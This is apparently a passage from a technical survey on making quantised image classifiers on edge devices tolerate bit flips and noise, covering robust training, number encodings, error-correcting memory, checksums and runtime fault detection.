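The size of the weight changes matters as much as their kind. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, added random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18 and measured its accuracy on CIFAR-100. They compared ordinary training with SAM and with training that adds random noise to the weights. The noise is a share of the largest weight in each filter, and the table gives the best result for each method:

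| Noise in the weights | Ordinary training | SAM | Random weight noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 81.2% | 79.0% |
| 2% | 77.2% | 79.1% | 77.7% |
| 5% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| 7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 61.4% |

SAM worked best against small noise, and training with random weight noise worked best against large noise. Jacobson and colleagues explain that when SAM searches too far from the current weights, it quickly leads training into a region where the slopes are so small that training stalls before reaching a good solution. Starting with small weight changes and gradually increasing them raised accuracy at 7% noise to 60.2% for SAM and 65.3% for random weight noise.

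They also found that training worked best with slightly more noise than the test had. For 5% test noise, for example, 6% training noise worked best. Their theory bounds the loss on new pictures by the sum of two terms. One is the training loss with noisy weights, which grows with the training noise. The other depends on the size of the weights relative to the training noise, so it shrinks as the noise increases.

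The same pattern appeared in simulations of analog chips, which store each weight as an electrical property of a memory cell. On a type of cell with large errors, accuracy was 65.6% with ordinary training, 68.4% with SAM and 74.0% with random weight noise. On a more precise type, SAM was slightly ahead. Jacobson and colleagues' main tests did not include noisy pictures or bit flips.

One can still estimate where this training might help with INT8 flips. Flipping a top bit changes one weight by about the size of the largest weight the range allows, while 5% noise changes every weight a little. If all the inputs are equal, the flip changes the output by about 1/(0.05√n) times as much as the noise does, where n is the number of weights in the filter. This ratio is 0.42 for a standard filter with 2,304 weights, so a network that tolerates 5% noise may well tolerate the flip. For a depthwise filter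 with nine weights, it is 6.7. MobileNet and other lightweight classifiers rely on depthwise filters, so training with weight noise may leave them vulnerable to flips in those layers.

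## Choosing number formats and training for errors

Random noise in the weights is only a rough imitation of a flipped bit. Other methods train with real flips, or change how the device stores the weights so that each flip does less harm. The label "quantisation-aware" can cover three different things:

- training for rounding, so that the network stays accurate after conversion to integers
- a robust encoding, meaning ranges and integer formats in which a flip causes a smaller error
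- training with flips, in which the program damages stored bits while the network learns

Ordinary quantisation-aware training prepares a network only for rounding errors. At each step, the program rounds the weights, runs the images through the rounded network and measures the loss. Because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, the program ignores rounding when it calculates the weight changes, which it applies to a full-precision copy. If a weight of 0.2983 rounds to 0.300, the network predicts with 0.300 but training adjusts 0.2983. This training makes the network tolerant of errors of up to half a step, here 0.002, but a flipped top bit causes an error about 250 times as large.

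### The encoding

Stutz and colleagues combined all three. Their main test network, described in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, has 5.5 million weights, about the size of a phone classifier, though it sorts only the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. They changed the 8-bit encoding one detail at a time, trained each version for rounding, and measured the share of pictures it misclassified:

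| Encoding | No flips | 0.05% of bits wrong | 0.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.6% | 86.0% | 90.7% |
| One range per layer | 4.4% | 5.5% | 24.8% |
| Also: range from smallest to largest weight | 4.4% | 6.5% | 40.8% |
| Also: unsigned integers | 4.4% | 7.0% | 17.0% |
| Also: rounding to the nearest integer | 4.3% | 5.1% | 11.3% |

Without bit flips, the five versions are almost equally accurate, so an ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish between them. The largest gain comes from giving each layer its own range. With a shared range, the layer with the largest weights determines how much a top-bit flip changes a weight in every other layer.

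The gains from rounding and from unsigned integers are harder to explain. Programs often convert a number to an integer by dropping the fraction, which turns 74.575 into 74 instead of 75. Rounding to the nearest integer barely changed accuracy without bit errors but greatly improved it with them. In a 4-bit version with clipped weights, it cut the classification error at a bit error rate of 0.05% from 90.4% to 5.8%. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit of unsigned integers to the sign bit in signed integers, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range isn't symmetric around zero. But flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer moves it by 128 steps in either format, so the expected squared error in the weight is the same. Some of the difference may come from how the program drops fractions from negative numbers, or from chance differences between trained networks.

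The table doesn't include LiteRT's combination of signed integers, a symmetric range and a separate scale for each channel. Separate scales should help by narrowing the ranges, but they also add more values that are sensitive to bit flips. A developer should therefore test the encoding that the converter produces.

### Why clipping the weights helps

Weight clipping forces every weight back into an interval from −w to w after each training step. The results for the best 8-bit encoding were:

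| Limit w | Error without flips | Error at 0.1% | Error at 1% | Confidence without flips | Confidence at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 5.5% | 32.1% | 97.4% | 78.4% |
| 0.15 | 4.4% | 5.3% | 13.1% | 96.9% | 88.4% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 5.6% | 8.9% | 96.7% | 93.0% |
| 0.05 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 7.2% | 95.9% | 94.7% |
| 0.025 | 7.1% | 7.4% | 8.2% | 84.7% | 83.3% |

Confidence is the average probability that the network gives to its chosen class.

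A smaller range makes the error from each bit flip smaller, but that alone is not enough to reduce the harm. If the range and every weight shrink to a tenth, the errors and the signal both shrink to a tenth. The order of the class scores and the harm from a flip then usually stay the same.

Clipping works because training also rewards high confidence, which requires large gaps between the class scores. When no single weight can be large, those gaps have to come from many weights. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, all equal to 1, and should output 1. If it uses one weight of 1.0 and nine near zero, the number format's range has to reach 1.0, so a top-bit flip in any of the ten weights can change the output by about 1.0. With ten weights of 0.1 and a range that reaches only 0.1, the same flip changes the output by about 0.1.

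The formula for flip errors gives a rough estimate of the benefit of spreading weights evenly over the range. At a bit error rate of 1%, the typical error is 46% of the typical weight if the weights follow a bell curve and the range extends four standard deviations on each side of the mean, but 20% if the weights are spread evenly.

Stutz and colleagues tested their explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network to be only 90% confident in the correct class. If training for high confidence contributes to the protection, label smoothing should weaken it. At a bit error rate of 1%, label smoothing raised the classification error from 13.1% to 29.4% with a limit of 0.15. With a limit of 0.05, it made almost no difference (7.2% and 7.3%), presumably because the network then needs many weights to reach even 90% confidence.

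Clipping hardly helps when few bits are wrong. At a bit error rate of 0.1%, a clipping limit of 0.1 gave no gain over the unclipped network and lowered clean accuracy by half a point. A limit of 0.15 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points, so it is the safer choice for a device at normal voltage.

### Training with random flips

The last part of the method, training with random flips, adds damage to each training step:

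1. Clip the weights and convert them to integers.
2. Run a batch of pictures with the intact integers and calculate how the weights should change.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, run the same batch again and repeat the calculation.
4. Average the two results and apply them to the full-precision weights.

Each step uses a new random pattern of flips. The pass without flips protects clean accuracy and keeps training stable. Adding flips from the start can prevent the network from learning, so the program adds them only once the loss has fallen below a set value. Running every batch twice roughly doubles the computation for training but does not slow the finished network.

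These are the error rates with a clipping limit of 0.1 and, where the training included flips, p = 1%:

| Network | No flips | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, robust encoding only | 4.3% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 68.7% |
| 8 bits, clipping | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.9% | 12.2% |
| 8 bits, clipping and flips | 4.9% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 8.7% |
| 4 bits, clipping | 5.3% | 7.7% | 10.6% | 15.8% |
| 4 bits, clipping and flips | 5.4% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 9.8% |

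Most of the improvement comes from clipping. A tighter limit of 0.05 without bit flips during training gives an error of 7.2% at a bit error rate of 1%, slightly better than the 7.4% in the table, but its clean error is 5.4% instead of 4.9%. Training with flips therefore gives similar protection with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Without clipping, training with flips leads the network to use a few very large weights, which widen the range, and it protects slightly less than clipping alone. Training with flips matters more under extreme conditions. On handwritten digits with 2-bit weights and 12.5% of the bits wrong, the error was 0.9% with both methods and 90% with clipping alone.

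Normalisation could be an obstacle on small devices. Batch normalisation rescales activations with fixed averages from training, and a converter usually merges it into the weights. Stutz and colleagues found that batch normalisation made their networks less robust to bit flips, so they used group normalisation instead. Group normalisation adds work on the device because it calculates new averages for every image.

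### Other chips and other voltages

A manufacturer could instead measure which cells fail on a chip and train a network for exactly that pattern, as the experiments in *MATIC* did. Each chip then needs its own measurement and network. Stutz and colleagues show that such a network can also do worse at a safer voltage, where fewer bits are wrong. They trained one with a fixed pattern in which 2.5% of the bits were wrong. It misclassified 7.9% of pictures with that pattern, but 14.1% when only 1% of the bits were wrong, even though the training pattern included all of those errors. The network had evidently come to depend on some of the faulty values.

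With clipping, the fixed-pattern network did better at the lower rate, with an error of 8.5%. But on new random patterns at a rate of 2.5%, its error was 61.6%.

Training with new random flips at every step avoids this problem. A network trained this way at a bit error rate of 1.5% misclassified 7.0% of pictures when tested with an error pattern from a real chip at a rate of 0.86%. With errors from the chip where they line up in columns, it misclassified 6.0% at a rate of 0.14%. The protection carries over less well to the chip with columns because, at higher rates, less than half as many wrong bits caused about the same share of misclassified pictures as on the other chip.

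### How much energy this saves

*Bit Error Robustness of DNNs* (Stutz) reports a test error of 5.37% when saving about 20% of memory energy and 6.18% when saving about 30%, compared with 4.3% for the ordinary network. The 30% saving corresponds to a bit error rate of about 1%. It requires a voltage about 16% below the minimum safe level, since energy varies with the square of the voltage. A later version of the method, with a separate clipping limit for each layer, saves about 20% with 8-bit weights while losing less than 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and about 30% with 4-bit weights while losing less than 2 points.

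The saving applies only to accesses to that memory, so if the memory used 60% of the energy for a picture, the device would save 18%. A standard error correction code would not make the lower voltage safe, because at a bit error rate of 1%, about 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two wrong bits, more than such a code can correct.

Low voltage can also cause arithmetic errors by slowing circuits, so the chip may store a wrong value before the correct result arrives. *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization* (2026) addresses these timing errors in a design for 2 nm chips. Its training method limits the weights so that running sums stay within the accumulator bits that still work reliably. Clipping protects against memory errors instead, so a device that lowers the voltage of both memory and arithmetic circuits may need both methods.

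### Learned ranges

Later methods try to avoid the drawbacks of training with bit flips. *MCEL* (2026) points out that this training can lower clean accuracy, especially at high bit error rates, and that the program must decide at random whether to flip each bit. For a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, that is 44 million decisions per step. *MCEL* proposes a loss function based on margins instead.

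*Robust Quantization for Enhanced Energy Efficiency and Bit Error Tolerance in DNNs* (Chitsaz Zade Allaf, 2023) describes a method that learns each layer's clipping limit α during training. α grows when the network would perform better with weights larger than the limit allows, and a penalty of λα²/2 shrinks it, so the designer sets the balance through λ. Weights outside the range are still updated, whereas many quantisation methods freeze them. The range is symmetric, which makes the arithmetic simpler than with the asymmetric range in Stutz's method.

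The accuracy of a 4-bit ResNet-18 on ImageNet shows the trade-off:

| Penalty λ | No flips | 0.1% of bits wrong | 1% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.1% | 63.3% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 69.3% | 67.0% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 66.6% | 65.1% | 47.3% |

At a bit error rate of 0.2%, the learned ranges kept accuracy above 65%, compared with 41% for per-layer clipping and 53% for a standard method that learns the step size for accuracy alone. ResNet-20, a network small enough for a microcontroller, showed a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. Raising λ from 0.0005 to 0.01 lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points but raised accuracy at a 1% bit error rate from 77.7% to 88.6%.

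Bit errors reduce accuracy much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. At a bit error rate of 1%, even the most robust ResNet-18 classified less than half of the ImageNet images correctly. Results on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes of tiny images, are therefore a poor guide to how far a designer can lower the voltage for a harder task.

Chitsaz Zade Allaf could not get training with bit flips to converge on ImageNet, even at low flip rates. With ResNet-20, training failed at a rate of 1% but worked at 0.5%. Stutz and colleagues succeeded at 1% and above on a different network, perhaps because they also ran each batch with intact weights and waited before adding flips.

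The ImageNet result for ResNet-18 is no reason to prefer 4 bits to 8. With 0.05% of the bits wrong, the 8-bit network's accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 68.3% for the 4-bit network, but the 8-bit network had only one epoch (one pass through the training pictures) to adapt its ranges, and the 4-bit network had 110. When Stutz and colleagues trained both formats in the same way, 8 bits did slightly better than 4.

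Chitsaz Zade Allaf also estimated the energy per image on a simulated accelerator that keeps only the weights in low-voltage memory. At 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the learned ranges needed 140 microjoules, compared with 203 for the closest alternative, per-layer clipping with bit flips during training.

### LEAN

Rahaman and Bhunia (2026), in *LEAN*, start from the weights where a flip does the most harm. They estimate the damage from flipping the top bit of weight i as

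dᵢ = |gᵢ| × 128s,

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and s is the layer's step size. In an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the 1% of weights with the highest scores account for about a fifth of the total damage.

LEAN adds two penalties during ten extra epochs of training. The range penalty shrinks the largest 1% of weights in each layer, which reduces s. The tail penalty lowers the slopes of the most sensitive 1% of weights. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the two penalties cut the number of weights above the original damage threshold by a factor of 5 to 13 and lowered clean accuracy by at most half a percentage point. The extra epochs take about 1.5 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, or nine minutes for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a workstation graphics card.

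Estimated damage can be misleading, so Rahaman and Bhunia also flipped real bits and measured the rise in the loss. They report the average for the 100 worst weights they found:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Weights above the threshold | Rise in loss per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 1.00% | 0.031 |
| Range penalty only | 95.1% | 0.13% | 0.012 |
| Tail penalty only | 94.5% | 0.87% | 0.030 |
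| Tail penalty only, ten times stronger | 94.1% | 0.35% | 0.031 |
| Both | 94.9% | 0.11% | 0.009 |

The range penalty accounts for most of the reduction in harm from bit flips. The strong tail penalty alone makes the network appear safer, but real flips do as much harm as before. Four fifths of the weights that remain above the threshold are in the first layers, which have few outlying weights to shrink.

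Rahaman and Bhunia designed LEAN mainly to work with an error correction code on the most sensitive 1% of weights. With this code, the LEAN network kept about 94% accuracy in all three training runs after 300 bit flips chosen to do the most harm. An ordinary network with the same code fell to 26% after 200. These results assume that the code corrects every flip it covers, since Rahaman and Bhunia did not simulate it. Without a code, accuracy after 25 chosen flips was 36% with LEAN, 48% with learned ranges and 11% with ordinary training.

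The evidence for random flips is much thinner because it comes from only one bit error rate, 6%. When random flips hit the least sensitive 80% of an ordinary network's weights, accuracy fell from 95% to 88%. With LEAN, it fell only to 94.1%, even though the flips could hit nearly 95% of the weights. The ordinary network's result is surprisingly good, given that Stutz's unclipped network misclassified 32% of pictures with only 1% of its bits wrong. Leaving out the most sensitive weights may explain part of the difference, but the test needs repeating at several rates and with more random patterns.

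### Three methods and the networks behind them

| | Clipping with random flips | Learned ranges | LEAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One limit for all weights, plus training flips | A separate limit for each layer | Outlying weights and the most sensitive 1% |
| Size of the main test networks | 5.5 million weights | 0.27 to 11.7 million | 11 to 138 million |
| Cost in clean accuracy | 0.6 points | 0.6 to 3.5 points | Up to 0.5 points |
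| Cost in training | About twice the computation | Up to 110 extra epochs on ImageNet | Ten extra epochs at 1.5 times the usual cost |

The drawbacks of learned ranges were measured by comparing a weak penalty with a stronger one. The gains are not directly comparable, because the networks, datasets and kinds of bit flip differ. Still, all three methods get much of their benefit from fitting the range closely around the weights the network uses.

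LEAN's smallest vision network has more weights than most lightweight classifiers, and the main tests of all three methods use ordinary convolutions. MobileNet's depthwise filters may gain less, because clipping works by spreading a signal over many weights and a 3-by-3 depthwise filter has only nine. The methods have yet to be tested on a MobileNet.

### Binary networks

Binary networks take the limit on each weight to its extreme, and in Bacellar and colleagues' tests only lookup-table networks withstood random flips better.

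Training binarized networks to tolerate very high bit error rates is still difficult. *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks* (Buschjäger, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that training with bit flips takes a great deal of computation and stops working at high error rates. It also reports that a network's tolerance is closely related to how much its neurons vary in importance. This fits the explanation that clipping helps a network survive flips by keeping any single part from carrying too much of the signal.

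Training with flips can also fit a binary network too closely to the error rate used in training. *Towards Explainable Bit Error Tolerance of Resistive RAM-Based Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) removed this problem by changing how training calculates the effect of a flip. The paper also proposed a measure of robustness, which tracked accuracy under flips in fully connected networks but not in convolutional networks trained on pictures of clothing. Training a network to score well on the measure did not make it more accurate under flips. Such measures can help explain tolerance, but networks still need to be tested with real flips.

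Binary weights offer little protection against an attacker. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that a few chosen sign flips can still disable a network after binarisation. In many of the 48 ImageNet classifiers they tested, up to 100,000 random sign flips made little consistent difference to accuracy, yet two chosen flips ruined an 8-bit MobileNetV2. A binary format limits the size of each error but not how much the rest of the network depends on the damaged weight. Many binary networks also keep some layers and scales in higher precision, where the size of an error isn't limited in this way.

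Training a network on bit flips chosen to do damage can reduce the harm from such flips but does not remove it. Stutz and colleagues trained an 8-bit network this way, and its error rate was 26.2% under up to 320 such flips, compared with more than 90% for an undefended network.

### Noise in the picture and in analogue circuits

Analogue computing offers a direct test of whether an integer format absorbs small errors by rounding them away. Analogue chips represent numbers as voltages, currents or light, which saves energy but adds noise to every result. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, Wang, Borras and colleagues simulated this by adding Gaussian noise to the activations after every layer of three CIFAR-10 classifiers.

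They measured robustness by the midpoint noise level, the noise at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to random guessing. They compared adaptive scaling, in which each group of activations has its own step size, with one fixed step size for all activations:

| Network | Parameters | FP32 | 8 bits, adaptive step | 8 bits, large fixed step | FP32, trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
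| LeNet-5 | 0.06 million | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1.74 | 2.59 |
| VGG-11 | 132.9 million | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 2.96 |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 3.02 |

With adaptive steps, all three 8-bit networks were less robust than their FP32 versions. A large fixed step improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy. VGG-11's clean accuracy fell from 87.7% to 76.8% at the step size in the table, and to the level of random guessing at a slightly larger step. ResNet-18 lost only 1.3 points.

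Training with noise worked far better, and quantisation added no further robustness. A 4-bit ResNet-18 trained with noise had a midpoint of 2.77, compared with 3.02 in FP32. Quantisation still makes the network smaller, so using both is useful on a device.

These gains are probably a best case. The training noise always had the same strength as the test noise, whereas a real chip's noise can change with temperature and age. The noise also had a fixed size, so a network could reduce its effect by producing larger activations, which a real circuit's limited voltage range might not allow.

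Rounding is a poor way to remove random errors from activations. Suppose activations range from 0 to 6 and are stored in 4 bits, so one step is 0.4, and each activation has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the correct values are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, rounding removes about 88% of the errors. But the other 12% become a full step of 0.4, so the root-mean-square error rises from 0.06 to 0.14. Rounding reduces the total error only if training keeps the activations away from the boundaries.

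The same argument applies to camera noise once it reaches the activations, though Wang and colleagues did not add noise to the pictures. The argument fits the ImageNet-C results for ResNet-18, in which 8-bit weights and activations made little difference under noise and 2-bit ones made accuracy much worse.

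## Detecting, correcting and containing errors while the device runs

Robust training and a tight number format reduce the harm from a flipped bit but don't detect it. Checks that run alongside the classifier can detect a damaged weight, restore it, or limit how far the error spreads. Each check covers only part of the device, and checks on memory and arithmetic can't detect noise in a photograph.

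### Parity and error-correcting memory

A parity bit is an extra bit that makes the number of ones in a group even. The stored weight 75 is 01001011, which has four ones, so its parity bit is 0. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd, and the hardware detects the error when it next reads the byte. Parity doesn't identify which bit flipped, and it can't detect two flips in the same byte. One parity bit per byte adds 12.5% to the memory, and one per 64 bits adds 1.6%.

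With the same 12.5% of extra memory, an error correction code adds eight check bits to each 64-bit word and can repair a single flipped bit. Seven of the check bits record the parity of different, overlapping groups of bits, so the combination of checks that fail identifies the flipped bit. The eighth covers the whole word and distinguishes one flip, which the hardware corrects, from two, which it can only report. Three flips can look like one, and the hardware may then change a correct bit.

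The oral cancer classifier's 4.9 MB of INT8 weights would need another 0.61 MB for check bits, or about 12% more memory. A microcontroller with 32-bit words needs seven check bits per word, which adds 22%.

Particle strikes are so rare at ground level that two separate strikes should almost never damage the same word. Low-voltage memory is harder to protect. At a bit error rate of 0.00001, there is only about a 15% chance that at least one of the classifier's 612,500 words contains two or more errors. At a rate of 0.001, about 1,500 words contain two or more errors, and the code can't repair them.

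### Checksums and reloading

Many edge devices have error correction in flash but not in the working memory that holds the weights. Software can fill this gap with a checksum, a short number calculated from all the data in a layer:

1. When the developer builds the program, a tool calculates a checksum for each layer and stores it in flash.
2. The device regularly recalculates each checksum from its working copy.
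3. If the two differ, the device copies that layer from flash again and checks the new copy.
4. If the new copy also fails, the memory itself is faulty, and the device has to use another block, raise the voltage or stop.

Reloading the weights does not help with low-voltage errors, because the same weak cells fail again.

The simplest checksum is the sum of the weights. A single bit flip changes the sum by a power of two, so the check always detects it. Two random flips in INT8 weights cancel about one time in 16, when they hit the same bit position in opposite directions. A 32-bit cyclic redundancy check, a standard checksum based on division, misses about one in four billion random error patterns. Either checksum takes about four bytes per layer.

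A checksum adds little computation because it reads each weight once, while a convolution uses each weight many times. MobileNetV2 has 3.5 million parameters and needs about 300 million operations per picture, so computing a plain sum of the weights once per picture adds roughly 1%. Checking after every 100 pictures cuts this to 0.01%, but damaged weights may then label up to 100 pictures before the error is detected. A screening tool could hold back its results until the next check has passed.

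Some checksums are designed to detect bits that an attacker flips deliberately. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) summarises two of them, with results for ResNet-18. RADAR stores a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights. It detects 96.1% of attacks, uses 5.6 KB and adds less than 1% to the computation. HASHTAG compares hashes (digital fingerprints) of the layers. It detects 100% of attacks and uses 1.8 KB. These rates may not apply to accidental flips because, according to Abumandour and colleagues, RADAR concentrates on the top bits of the weights and HASHTAG on the layers an attacker would most likely choose.

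Abumandour and colleagues also point out that most protections of this kind cover only the weights, not the more sensitive 32-bit biases. A checksum for a whole layer should include its biases and scales, which adds almost no overhead. But a checksum of stored data cannot detect errors that arise later in a multiplier or an activation.

### Checking the arithmetic with a sum

A different checksum tests the calculation itself. Leaving out the bias, a fully connected layer computes y = Wx, where W is the table of weights. Adding up all the outputs gives

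Σᵢ yᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ) xⱼ.

The sum in brackets is the total of column j of the table. The outputs must therefore add up to the same number as multiplying each column total by its input and adding the results, which takes only one extra row of multiplications.

Suppose a layer has three outputs with weights (2, −1), (3, 4) and (−5, 2), and its inputs are 3 and 2. The outputs are 4, 17 and −11, which add up to 10. The weight columns sum to 0 and 5, and 0 × 3 + 5 × 2 is also 10.

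If the top bit of the weight 3 flips, the weight becomes −125. The second output falls from 17 to −367, and the outputs add up to −374 instead of 10. The check catches this only if the device calculated the column sums before the flip. If it calculates them from the damaged table, the first column adds up to −128, and −128 × 3 + 5 × 2 is also −374, so the check misses the error. The developer should therefore calculate the column sums in advance and store them in protected memory.

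The comparison is exact for integers because the order of addition doesn't matter. Large layers can overflow a 32-bit total, so *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) uses 64-bit totals. A microcontroller could instead let both totals wrap around at 32 bits, and would then miss only errors that are multiples of 2³². With floating-point numbers, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even without a fault, so the check needs a tolerance. It then misses small errors and can still raise false alarms.

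The device has to make the comparison before applying ReLU or converting the sums back to 8 bits, because neither step preserves the equality. Fast programs usually combine these steps with the convolution, so adding the check may mean rewriting the most optimised code.

### Convolutions and the depthwise problem

For a convolution, the tool adds all the filters together, weight by weight, to make one checksum filter. At every position, this filter's output must equal the sum of the other channels. With 256 filters, the extra filter adds about 0.4% to the multiplications. The checksum weights can be too large for 8 bits, so an INT8 program may have to split them across several filters.

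This check misses a damaged input, because the ordinary filters and the checksum filter both read the same wrong value. Hari and colleagues therefore tested a second version that also sums the inputs and reduces the whole layer to one comparison. It can catch a damaged input if the device computes the sum before the damage occurs. When they exposed a large graphics chip to a particle beam, the filter-only check missed some errors that appeared to come from damaged inputs. They saw no undetected errors with the second version.

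The saving depends on how many filters share the same input. In a depthwise layer each filter has its own input channel, so a checksum filter for that channel is just a copy of the original filter, and checking the layer means doing it twice. Summing over positions is cheaper, but the outputs and inputs still need adding up, and a depthwise layer does little other work to spread that cost over. For layers with 256 channels in and out, counting an addition as one operation, the approximate extra work is:

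| Layer | Operations per position | Checksum filter | Sums of inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3-by-3 | 589,824 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pointwise | 65,536 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Depthwise 3-by-3 | 2,304 | 111% | 22% |

The last column assumes a large grid and a program that finds the input sum for each window position by subtracting edge rows and columns from the total.

The depthwise check that takes less computation also can't detect damaged weights. It multiplies the input sums by the stored weights, so a damaged weight changes both sides of the comparison equally. Column sums can't detect the damage either, because no two channels share an input. The device needs a second copy of the depthwise weights or an ordinary memory checksum. In a depthwise separable block with 256 channels, the copy adds only 3.4% to the block's weights.

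Counting operations also understates the slowdown, because the device has to move the data again. Hari and colleagues found that their more complete check added less than 1% to the arithmetic of VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet50, but they estimated that it added 6 to 23% to the running time on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a powerful edge computer. NVIDIA's library is closed, so they timed the extra steps separately and added the results. Summing the outputs added relatively the most time for ResNet50, which has many 1-by-1 convolutions. MobileNet consists mostly of 1-by-1 and depthwise convolutions, so its overhead would probably be at the high end of the 6 to 23% range or above it.

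*FT-CNN* (2020) reports an overhead below 8% for AlexNet, YOLO, VGG-19 and ResNet-18, even in runs with errors. It extends the checksums to grouped convolutions, and depthwise layers are the extreme case of these. But the results for these four networks don't show how much overhead the check would add on a MobileNet.

### Limits on activations

Range limits stop an implausibly large activation from reaching the next layer, without identifying what caused it. To set the limits, the developer runs the intact network on clean pictures and records the largest value in each layer. *Terminal Brain Damage* uses a validation set, and a method called Ranger uses a fifth of the training pictures. On the device, the program replaces any value above the limit with the limit. This takes one or two comparisons per activation and a couple of stored numbers per layer.

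Like ReLU6, these limits work well against exponent errors in FP32. The damaged channel is still wrong, and may hold the maximum allowed value at every position, but its values are no longer large enough to make all the other channels negligible.

Clipping gives every excessive value in a channel the same size, which erases the pattern they formed. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* tests two alternatives. One rescales the excessive values to preserve their relative sizes. The other works out which bit flip could have produced an excessive value and reverses it. This inference is sound only when the flip occurred in an activation, because a damaged weight affects the result through a long sum.

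INT8 networks already limit each activation, so they gain much less from the limits that Ranger adds. Abumandour and colleagues measured this on six small and medium-sized convolutional networks, including a MobileNetV1 with 211,000 parameters that detects people in pictures. They flipped bits in the 32-bit parameters until accuracy fell to random guessing. Ranger did not change the share of runs that ended this way for any network. In 91% of the activation layers, its limits were exactly the smallest and largest values that the INT8 format allowed.

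A flip in a high bit of a bias pushes a whole channel to its limit for every image, and clipping leaves it there. Setting separate limits for each channel reduced the share of failed runs on ResNet50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but at least 96.8% of runs still failed on the other five networks, including the MobileNet. These tests deliberately flipped bits in the most sensitive parameters, so the figures don't apply to accidental flips. Random flips in INT8 weights may leave little for clipping to correct. In one small 8-bit network, *Terminal Brain Damage* found no parameter among 62,600 where a single flip did severe damage.

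### Watching for unusual activations

An activation can be abnormal without exceeding any limit. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) adds counters to the accelerator that record statistics for each layer, such as the share of zeros and how often extreme values occur. A small classifier, trained in advance, decides whether these statistics suggest damaged weights. The system then finds the layer that has changed most and moves its unusual weights back towards the layer's normal statistics.

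The method detected bit flips with up to 98% accuracy on vision models and restored nearly all of the models' accuracy. In a 28 nm design, it adds less than 4% to the chip's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the time per picture. It needs new hardware, so it can't protect existing phones.

When faults are this rare, a monitor's false alarms matter more than its detection rate. A camera that classifies one picture a second makes about 31.5 million classifications a year. A monitor that raised a false alarm on 0.01% of them would produce about 3,150 false alarms a year, while a real flip in the weights occurs only once every century or so. A memory checksum gives no such false alarms, and reloading the weights from an intact copy restores them exactly. Statistical repair is more useful where no such copy exists.

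### Protecting the most sensitive parts

A device without enough memory to protect every weight bit can protect only the bits that matter most. The top two bits of INT8 weights account for fifteen sixteenths of the expected squared error from random flips. A tool could collect these bits from 32 weights into one 64-bit word and add eight check bits. This would add 3.1% to the weight memory, or 153 KB for the oral cancer classifier, compared with 0.61 MB for protecting every bit. Collecting the bits takes time, so this method suits a periodic check better than a check on every read.

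Biases are worth protecting fully. In the six networks that Abumandour and colleagues tested, the expected squared effect of a bit flip on the class scores was 65 to 12,000 times larger in a typical bias array than in a typical weight array. Biases take up so few bits that storing a second copy, with its own checksum, adds very little overhead.

Choosing which layers to protect requires testing the particular network. *RAPID-DNN* damaged 1% of the values in one layer at a time. In ResNet18, the first layer was by far the most sensitive, with an average accuracy loss of 39 percentage points over several kinds of fault. In MobileNetV2, protecting only the first layer would have missed the three most sensitive layers, which were pointwise layers spread through the network, each with an average loss of 18 to 20 points.

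Velčický and colleagues protect every weight by storing its value as a longer code word, chosen so that damaging changes require many bit flips. In ordinary 4-bit storage, 5 is 0101 and −3 is 1101, so a single flip turns one into the other. In their example, the same change takes seven flips with the code words. Attacks needed 6.6 to 7.6 times as many flips on 4-bit networks and 11.3 to 12.4 times as many on 8-bit ones, without retraining or loss of accuracy.

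The codes need 50 to 125% more memory. That may be worthwhile against an attacker who can choose which bits to flip, but ordinary error correction handles isolated accidental flips with 12.5% more memory. On a microcontroller with 2 MB for the network, the designer would have to use a much smaller classifier to make room for the codes.

### Placing layers on more reliable hardware

Some devices have several accelerators and can divide a network's layers between them. *AFarePart* and *RAPID-DNN*, which share five authors, choose the division with an evolutionary search. The search generates many assignments of layers to accelerators, estimates the time, energy and fault-related loss of accuracy for each, and combines the best ones into new candidates. Both papers simulate two accelerator designs, Eyeriss and SIMBA. The comparison method, CNNParted, optimizes only for time and energy.

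In *RAPID-DNN*, new assignments raised the average accuracy of five networks under sign-bit faults from 46.37% to 56.24% at an injection probability of 10%, and took 2.38% more time and 3.34% more energy across the five. MobileNetV2 improved from 74.69% to 78.82%, with 0.75% more energy and practically no change in running time.

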